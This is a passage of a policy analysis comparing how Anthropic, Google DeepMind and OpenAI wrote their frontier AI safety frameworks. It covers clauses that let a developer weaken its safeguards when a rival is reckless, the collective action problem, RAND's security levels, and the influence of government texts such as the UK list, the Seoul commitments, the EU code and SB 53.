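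Anthropic rejected this reasoning in September 2023. Under version 1.0 of the RSP, a model's safety level depended on how much risk the model added to a baseline. Anthropic could lower the level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it left other companies' language models out of the baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from its own model would not be acceptable just because another company's model posed the same risk.

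The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments and while making its case public as far as possible. A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not normally have qualified.

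In a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

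Anthropic did not include this footnote in its list of the most notable changes in version 2.0. It kept rivals' models out of the test for whether a model was dangerous, which still compared the model with the online resources of 2023. A rival's release could therefore weaken the safeguards that a threshold required, but it could not bring a model back below the threshold.

Google DeepMind had a looser provision by February 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework, archived by AGORA, presented the security level for each CCL as the minimum for the whole field and said these recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. If four of five companies with equally dangerous models guard their weights well, a thief can still steal the fifth company's. For models that could fully automate AI research, the framework recommended level 4 on RAND's scale but stressed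 that the whole field would have to adopt it.

Google DeepMind also said it might adjust a security level if its model was not meaningfully different in capability from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

OpenAI's clause, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, is the most detailed of the four. It applies if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. When OpenAI announced the new version in April 2025, it gave four conditions:

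- It would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the framework, OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are stronger. Its timing condition is stricter than Anthropic's was in 2024, because a rival must already have acted before OpenAI can use the clause.

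OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this routine judgment. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major deployments and might disclose a rival's influence there, but the framework does not require it to acknowledge that influence separately.

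### One reckless release under four policies

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The model usually refuses dangerous requests, but users soon find an easy way around the refusals. Another developer has an equally capable model ready and would like to release it without a costly classifier that also blocks some legitimate biology questions.

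| Policy | May the developer weaken its safeguards? | Who decides? | What must it disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | Only if the situation is an extreme emergency | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and governments | Its case for loosening the rules, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Yes, if the rival poses a serious risk to the world and Anthropic would add little | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | The revised policy, before it takes effect, and the overall level of risk from AI, including its own |
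| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | Possibly for security, but it has no specific provision for the classifier | Internal governance bodies | Nothing specific to the change, though it aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not dealt with |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes, if it meets the four conditions | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |

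OpenAI's clause does not name a decision maker, so the table assumes that the company's usual procedure applies.

The policies have different implications if terrorists use the rival's model in an attack. Under Anthropic's 2024 footnote and OpenAI's clause, the attack would strengthen the case for lowering safeguards, because it would show that the rival had already raised the risk. Under Google DeepMind's version 2.0, it would weaken the case, because the rival's model would now have been used to cause harm. Google DeepMind treated other models as evidence that a capability might be less dangerous than it had feared, while Anthropic and OpenAI were concerned that their own safeguards might no longer do much good.

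### The argument for counting rivals' models

The case for lowering safeguards in response to a rival has six steps:

1. A developer should judge its choices by their effect on the total risk to the world.
2. A rival has already made a dangerous ability available with weak safeguards.
3. People who cannot get dangerous help from the developer's model will get it from the rival's.
4. The developer's strong safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
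5. Those safeguards have real costs, such as delays, refusals to legitimate scientists and lost influence over how the technology develops.
6. The developer may therefore use weaker safeguards.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a company is responsible for the harm its own product does, whatever its competitors sell. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who knowingly sells poison to a murderer is still responsible even if the shop next door would have sold it too.

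The rival's conduct can also be hard to establish. Outsiders can try to jailbreak a public model, but they cannot easily see how well the company monitors its users or how quickly it closes their accounts. Forecasts are even less reliable, because a rival that seems about to release a dangerous model without safeguards may add them at the last moment.

The third step, that blocked attackers will switch models, is the most doubtful. Many attackers will not know which model has the weakest safeguards. Someone who gets an incomplete or mistaken answer from one model can check it with another, so a second model with weak safeguards may help even people who already use the first. The rival may later repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, leaving the developer that weakened its own safeguards in response with the weakest protection. The argument is strongest when the rival has published its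 model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

The developer bears most of the costs in the fifth step, while the public gets most of the protection. A company that compares the two itself therefore has a reason to overestimate the costs and underestimate the protection.

### Five small risks

Even if each developer estimates its own marginal risk correctly, the total can be large. In an example with invented numbers, five developers have equally capable models. Each model adds no risk with strong safeguards but creates a 0.8% chance per year of a catastrophic attack with weak ones. Each developer considers anything below 1% negligible.

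All five developers can weaken their safeguards and still pass their own tests. If they all do, the chance of a year without an attack is 0.992⁵, or about 96.1%, so the total risk is about 3.9% a year and about 33% over ten years.

This calculation assumes that each model leads to separate attacks. Under the marginal-risk argument's assumption that attackers switch freely between models, they all need only one weakly protected model, and we can put the total risk at 4% a year however many other weak models there are.

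| Developers with weak safeguards | Yearly risk if each model leads to separate attacks | Yearly risk if attackers switch freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 4% |

If attackers can switch freely between models, the fifth developer adds no risk. But any of the five could truthfully say the same about its own model, given what the other four are doing. The five marginal risks would add up to zero, even though the five companies together cause a 4% chance of catastrophe every year.

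Developers may also face what economists call a **collective action problem**, in which everyone would be better off if all of them acted, but each has little reason to act alone. With the same numbers, the risk over ten years disappears if all five developers restore their strong safeguards. If only one does, the risk falls from 33% to 27% when the models lead to separate attacks, and does not fall at all when attackers switch freely.

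A developer can avoid the accounting error by asking how much risk there would be if every company behaved as it does. Anthropic asked this question in its first Risk Report, alongside its estimate of marginal risk. In its policy, though, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, no developer alone can avoid the risks posed by the others, but the five together can.

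### The race to the bottom and the case against pausing alone

Critics of competitor clauses fear a race to the bottom, in which each company cites another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. This could happen even if every company acts in good faith, because a company knows its own safeguards in detail but sees a rival's only from outside. Two companies could each believe that the other's safeguards are weaker.

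OpenAI's clause addresses this by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. This prevents OpenAI from leading the race, but it does not set a minimum standard. If the rival's filters stop 30% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the requirement with filters that stop 40%, even if its old ones stopped 99%. The main protection against such a drop is the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. That condition could fail like the 1% test in the example, because several companies could each make a change that looks too small to matter.

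GovAI also points out that a company with an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal increase in risk was small "even when it wasn't".

The developers reply that strict safeguards at one company may leave the world less safe. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said the more responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

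Whether this argument is right depends on how other companies and governments would react to a pause. A leading developer that paused might just lose customers to its rivals, but it might also persuade people that the danger was real. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Probably every company considers itself more responsible than the others, so each could make the same argument.

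The reply justifies continuing to develop models better than it justifies weakening their safeguards, because a company can usually stay at the frontier while running a classifier that blocks questions about weapons. The difference is smaller for very demanding safeguards. If a company would need years to protect its weights from foreign intelligence services, requiring it to do so before going ahead amounts to requiring a pause.

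### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its main reason for rewriting the RSP in February 2026. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its 2023 proposal, led the rewrite.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans, which it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does", from recommendations for the industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It hopes to advance the recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems, and lobbying governments and industry groups. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety, and whether each case is good enough. If governments do this, it wants them to harmonize their rules so that countries do not compete by lowering standards.

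The gap between the two lists is widest for security. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to withstand even attackers backed by leading states, which would probably require protection at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" security research projects and take measures such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. According to GovAI, Karnofsky stressed how much effort even the existing ASL-3 protections had taken and said that RAND's level 5 was not currently possible.

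GovAI also points out that Anthropic's old policy began with a high standard, which the company could lower if competitors did not adopt similar measures. The new policy begins with a lower standard, which Anthropic raises if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy is stricter than the 2024 footnote if a rival recklessly releases a model with biological-weapons knowledge. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, so dropping the classifiers would depart from that plan. The new policy is weaker for safeguards that Anthropic has not yet built.

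Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model when the industry's overall risk is high. In that case its Risk Report has to cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

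If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds relatively little to total risk.

### Commitments that ratchet upward

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would make Anthropic do more. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

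| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
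| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay don't cover what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic would then have no clear lead and could not say that all its competitors were safe. One careless company would release Anthropic from matching the careful ones, unless they had a particular safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy. Uncertainty would also release it, because the promises depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

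In April 2026, Anthropic said that it might also pause in other circumstances. The current text says that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which Anthropic describes as mostly a clarification and not a significant change of substance. Anthropic disclosed in November, in the share-offering filing that Zinner discusses, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, as Eadicicco reported, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that drops a promise to pause can still do so, but outsiders have less basis for objecting if it decides not to.

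The third promise, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", is the easiest to trigger, since it requires only one competitor with a better safeguard. Suppose a rival develops a classifier that halves successful jailbreaks and adds 5% to the cost of running its model. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match that result if it could do so for about 5%, but not if its systems were so different that the same improvement would add 30%.

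The promise could spread good safeguards quickly, especially cheap ones. It is less useful for the costly measures that create the collective action problem. It also depends on companies disclosing enough about their safeguards for others to compare them.

### How critics received the rewrite

GovAI says its first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It was less worried about the change than others were, partly because the 2024 footnote had already made the commitment conditional and partly because it had doubted that Anthropic would pause.

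However, many people had thought the commitment was binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them. Some have lost trust in Anthropic's other promises. GovAI also fears that competitors will cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own policies without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. That would be a race to the bottom in written commitments, even if no company had yet weakened its safeguards.

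GovAI took a more positive view after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to play down its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added other measures. GovAI preferred the third option because it considered honesty about constraints better than a promise the company would not keep.

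That is a good argument against a misleading promise, but it does not show that Anthropic's new commitments are as strong as they could be. GovAI suggests further commitments that would burden the company relatively little and would not depend on rivals, such as setting minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability. It also argues that if regulation is the only solution to the collective problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, the company should campaign for it harder than it has. GovAI reports that Karnofsky thinks sufficient regulation does not look likely.

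### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind also gave competitors' conduct a larger role in its framework, but with less public explanation. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the factors it could consider before releasing a model that had reached a misuse CCL included the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. The company reasoned that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

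Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this provision and extends it to the new, lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a rival released a model recklessly, as in the earlier example, Google DeepMind could count that model as a reason to accept more risk from its own. An internal governance body would decide. The framework does not specifically require the company to announce that a rival's conduct influenced the decision, or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

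The provision is limited to people misusing a model. Google DeepMind does not list other companies' models among the considerations for releasing a model that can automate AI research. This makes sense, because an unsafe research model at another company would not make Google DeepMind's own any safer to use. The company also treats competitors' safeguards as one factor among several, including how well its own safeguards work and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

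Google DeepMind may accept security below the recommended level if its protection matches or exceeds that of models with similar capabilities or risks. The company has also changed its grounds for adjusting the recommendations themselves. In version 2.0, it referred to other models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.1, it refers instead to public models with weaker security and argues that stronger security would then bring little extra benefit. Google DeepMind has thus adopted the kind of marginal-risk reasoning that Anthropic used in 2024.

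Google DeepMind and Anthropic both now compare their safeguards with their rivals'. Google DeepMind can treat security that matches its rivals' as good enough, even if that falls short of what it recommends, while Anthropic has promised to try to catch up when a rival's safeguards are better.

### Signs of borrowing

OpenAI may well have had Anthropic's footnote in mind when it wrote its clause, but it is just as plausible that OpenAI arrived at the idea independently. Anthropic published the footnote six months before OpenAI's clause, and OpenAI's framework links to version 2.1 of the RSP, whose list of changes does not mention removing the footnote. Under both provisions, the company would publicly acknowledge what it was doing. However, OpenAI does not credit Anthropic with the idea, its wording is different, and only its clause requires the company to remain more protective than the rival.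 Any company that fears losing ground to a less careful competitor also has a reason to write such a clause.

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 and Anthropic's rewrite a year later resemble each other more closely. Both recommend about the same RAND level for models that can automate AI research, and both present it as a standard that the whole industry would have to adopt. Google DeepMind was first, so Anthropic could have borrowed the idea. However, both companies were using RAND's public scale, and Anthropic had learned from its own ASL-3 work how expensive the next step would be. Anthropic does not cite Google DeepMind for the change.

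Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards appears to be original. GovAI encouraged other companies to make similar commitments, but Google DeepMind did not add one when it revised its framework seven weeks after Anthropic rewrote its own. Under the promise, Anthropic would borrow from rivals as a matter of policy, although it does not say it would name the company whose safeguard it matched.

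## Outside templates that all three developers drew on

The first footnote in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, links to six background sources. Three are from rivals: Anthropic's updates to the RSP, Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework for California's SB 53, and OpenAI's announcement of version 2 of its framework. The other three are a UK government document, METR's index of company policies, and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports.

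The footnote also indirectly covers the policies of twelve companies, because the index, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, links to them. A developer could have taken many of the shared features from the outside documents without copying a rival.

### The UK government's list of practices

On 27 October 2023, five days before the first AI Safety Summit, officials published the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes nine processes for AI developers, starting with "responsible capability scaling", which has seven parts:

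- assessing risks before developing or deploying a model, and monitoring them afterwards;
- setting risk thresholds in advance;
- committing in advance to safeguards for each threshold, then assessing the risk that remains;
- adapting safeguards to each stage of development and deployment;
- preparing to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready;
- sharing details with governments and other AI companies;
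- making named people accountable, with checks by outsiders.

A developer could have built most of a safety framework from this list. The government also wanted thresholds to include observations so specific that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It suggested "intentionally lower buffer thresholds", so that developers would act before a model reached the most worrying level. It also advised companies to warn customers that a pause might reduce their access.

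OpenAI published its beta framework seven weeks later and Google DeepMind its first version nearly seven months later, so both could have used the list. Google DeepMind adopted the government's name for such policies in 2024. It may also have taken its safety buffer from the UK document. But the document contains no numbers, so it cannot explain why Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, combined a compute trigger with a three-month limit on fine-tuning.

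Some shared vocabulary may also come from the document. The government used the term "residual risk" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used it later. But the term is standard in risk management, so they could have found it in many other places.

Anthropic published its first RSP 38 days before the UK list came out. In it, Anthropic said its commitments were in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US, so the company may have known the UK government's thinking before officials published it.

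Influence also ran from the companies to the government. In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary asked leading companies to describe their safety policies, and the government set out nine headings for them to cover. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces the answers the company gave in a letter of 5 October, when its RSP was already in force. Officials therefore had Anthropic's account three weeks before they published their own document. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release from 27 October, describes responsible capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action".

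The government presented its list as a "potential menu", not a set of rules, and said companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. The list may have been a common source for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but some of Anthropic's ideas probably also reached them through it.

### The Seoul commitments

Seven months later, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, pledged to adopt many of these practices in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose those thresholds, monitor how close its models were to reaching them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

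The companies also promised to explain what part governments, academics and the public play in assessing their models and frameworks. They said they would give trusted parties, such as their home governments, more detailed information that they could not publish. Google DeepMind's plan to inform government authorities about some dangerous models fits both this promise and the earlier UK list.

The governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its first framework, so the final text could have influenced only later versions of the three frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that RSP 2.0 "helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments. The commitments gave the company a reason to keep certain features, but they were not the original source, because the first RSP already had thresholds, early warnings and a promise to pause.

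Neither the UK list nor the Seoul text allows a developer to weaken its safeguards because a rival has done so, or calls for separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Companies that share these features must have found them elsewhere or devised them separately.

The Seoul text also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the RSP. The pledge not to proceed makes no exception for competition, while Anthropic now says it cannot promise to follow its strictest recommendations if other companies don't. However, the text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. It also lets them define thresholds with any "relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that these include the risk from other companies' models.

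### METR's comparisons and the Frontier Model Forum

METR first published its comparison of company policies in August 2024. For the December 2025 version, it looked for nine elements in twelve companies' policies and counted the policies that contained each one. It also quoted the relevant passages, along with related ones from European and Californian rules. The counts don't measure how strict the companies' rules are or whether the companies follow them.

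The last column below gives METR's counts. The middle columns compare the same elements with the two government texts.

| Element | UK list, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Company policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | 9 |
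| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | Partly, in its advice on outside testers | No | 7 |
| When and how often to test | Yes | Yes, but with no fixed intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Yes | Yes | 12 |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine elements, as do those from Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, contains only four. The government texts covered nearly all of these elements, so their presence in two later frameworks is weak evidence that one copied the other.

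The rarest element, testing that brings out a model's full abilities, is also the only one missing from the Seoul commitments. A company that wrote its first framework to fulfil that pledge would not have been prompted to include it. This is only one case, and some companies may have left the element out because such testing is expensive, but it suggests that the later companies used the pledge as a checklist.

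METR warns that the policies differ substantially despite their common elements. Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophes. Magic, which develops coding models, and xAI, which makes Grok, rely much more on numerical test scores than most of the other developers.

METR counts both Anthropic and xAI as having capability thresholds, but the two companies' rules measure different things. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons describes how much a model could help someone with a basic technical background. xAI requires its system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's rule concerns the model's underlying ability, whereas a company can meet xAI's by training a very capable model to refuse.

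The passages METR quotes also include wording that could not have come from either government text. Microsoft's highest level for autonomy describes a model that can fully automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind had used nearly the same condition in its first framework, before Microsoft had a framework. General templates can explain why both companies have a threshold, but direct borrowing better explains a phrase this specific.

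METR's comparison came too late to shape the first version of any of the three frameworks, though it could have influenced the revisions. METR has also drafted two example frameworks, one for companies not yet at the frontier and one called *Example Safety and Security Framework*. It describes them as "illustrative only" and not as recommendations, but offers to help developers that are considering such a policy. METR, which proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, has therefore remained a possible common source, first as an adviser and later by making the policies easy to compare.

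The Frontier Model Forum is a less independent source because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded it with Microsoft. Its publications include *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief that METR recommends in its index. A developer can bring an idea from its own policy to the Forum, and its rivals can then adopt it from a jointly published paper. Outsiders would see the paper as the common source, even though the idea came from one of the companies.

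### RAND's security levels

RAND's scale for protecting model weights is easier to trace from one framework to another because its levels are numbered. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels, with higher levels intended for defending against more capable attackers. Level 2 mostly consists of applying good standard practice throughout the company.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Independent layers of security |
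|---|---|---|
| 3 | Those by criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| 5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

For each level, RAND also gave a benchmark list of measures that should provide this protection. At Level 3, for example, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. At Level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. At Level 5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND wrote that Level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

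RAND drew partly on the companies that would use its scale. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It also cited Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's beta framework as policies that need a shared understanding of what a company's security measures achieve. The people it thanked included Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who had both contributed to METR's 2023 proposal.

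The frameworks have used RAND's work in different ways:

| Date | Framework | Use of RAND's work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | Security measures for ASL-3, developed in consultation with RAND's authors |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, 1.0 | Its own security levels, matched to RAND's |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | No RAND level in its list of security practices for High models |
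| May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | RAND's report as one of several guides to follow "where appropriate" |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Level 2 for misuse, Level 3 for faster AI research, Level 4 for fully automated AI research |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, 3.1 | A new Level 2+ for misuse, with Levels 3 and 4 as before |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Roughly Level 4, as an industry-wide recommendation for novel weapons and automated research |

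RAND announced its final report on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). Anthropic had consulted the report's authors at least eight months earlier. Google DeepMind published its matching levels thirteen days before the announcement, presumably working from a draft or from RAND's 2023 interim report. Neither company therefore needed the other's framework to find the scale.

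Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. In a footnote to version 3.1, the company says its levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's and quotes RAND's statement that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. Google DeepMind can therefore aim for Level 3 without taking every measure on RAND's list. It also acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for models that can automate AI research, but calls it the most useful reference available.

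This flexibility is reasonable, because the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the top operations of the strongest states. But the flexibility also means two companies at "Level 4" could have quite different protections.

Google DeepMind's Level 2+ fills a gap in RAND's scale. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that wants protection from its own employees has to meet Level 3, which also requires much stronger defences against outside groups. Google DeepMind instead adds measures to Level 2, such as background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

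Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a similar compromise. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees among the attackers the standard must stop, much as RAND does at Level 3. But it left out about ten unusually capable non-state groups and any employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind could have followed Anthropic's example, but two companies that start from the same scale and want to avoid the full cost of Level 3 are likely to reach similar compromises even without copying each other.

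Anthropic now recommends roughly Level 4 to the whole industry, but for novel chemical and biological weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

OpenAI does not appear to have built its security rules around RAND's scale. METR quotes six kinds of practice that OpenAI requires for High models: threat modelling, several layers of defence, access management, secure development and supply chains, operational security, and audits. RAND recommends most of these too, but so do many general security guides. There is good evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used RAND's work, but not that OpenAI did.

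### How laws fixed the shared form

By 2025, governments had begun to write the common features into binding or semi-binding rules. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and all three companies signed it. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a system centred on assessing models before they reach the market.

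Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Model Report on each covered model for the EU's AI Office. The developers already similarly separated a general framework from the system card or model card for a particular release. But a regulator now receives the report, and the code specifies much of what it must contain.

The code, as METR quotes it, requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches the highest tier therefore has to define another.

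The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for the same four. This strongly suggests that OpenAI wrote that document with the code in mind, especially since it had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a few months before the code came out.

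Google DeepMind's wording has also moved closer to the EU's. Its first framework used the UK's term, but version 3.1 refers to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks". The company also promises to review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. The code sets nearly the same schedule for the same reasons.

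California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. In it, they must describe their capability thresholds and how they protect unreleased model weights. Ignoring this framework breaks the law, whereas a developer that ignored its voluntary policy mainly risked its reputation.

SB 53 also covers smaller disasters than the companies' own policies. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's first RSP gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. This difference helps explain why Anthropic keeps its compliance framework for the law separate from the RSP. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires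 large developers to publish their safety protocols.

Lawmakers could base this approach on existing practice, because twelve companies had published such policies by the end of 2025. Anthropic had said in RSP 2.0 that it wanted its approach to be "exportable" to other companies and eventually to regulators. But a law that follows existing practice may also preserve its weaknesses. SB 53, for example, requires developers to describe their thresholds but largely lets them decide how high those thresholds should be.

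Governments now also expect companies to learn from one another. In 2023 the UK encouraged companies to share their practices. At Seoul, the signatories promised to "take into account emerging best practice". The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), goes further, with signatories recognizing that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one developer publishes a clearly better test or safeguard, the others may now need to match it to follow the code.

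## Copying, shared templates or the same problem

The ratings in the table's last column are judgments. "Strong" means that the later developer referred to the earlier one and that the match is hard to explain without borrowing. "Weak" means that there is little evidence beyond the order of publication and a general similarity.

| Feature | Earliest dated text among the three | Later adopters | Possible outside source | Evidence for direct borrowing |
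|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards tied to capability thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | METR's proposal; the UK list | Weak for the idea, moderate for OpenAI's wording |
| Biological-weapons threshold based on the user's education | OpenAI, December 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Frontier Model Forum discussions | Moderate, in both directions |
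| Tests triggered by effective compute, with a safety buffer | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 (no numerical buffer); Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Advice from ARC Evals | Fairly strong for Google DeepMind, weak for OpenAI |
| Threshold for automated AI research | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024; Anthropic, October 2024 | Shevlane and colleagues | Weak |
| Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Shevlane and colleagues; the EU code | Very weak |
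| Separate capability and safeguards reports | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety-case methods | Strong for the names, weak for the contents |
| List of risks under study | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 | None known | Weak |
| General competitor clause | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 | METR's proposal | Weak to moderate |
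| Security goals based on RAND's work | Anthropic, September 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | RAND | Very weak |
| Regular company-wide risk reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | None | None known | No adoption to explain |

The table omits OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk because OpenAI took them partly from Meta, which is not one of the three companies.

### The case for direct borrowing

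The argument that OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic has four premises:

1. Anthropic published its framework first.
2. The other two companies knew about it when they wrote theirs.
3. Their frameworks share features with it that they would probably not have chosen on their own.
4. No outside source explains those features equally well.

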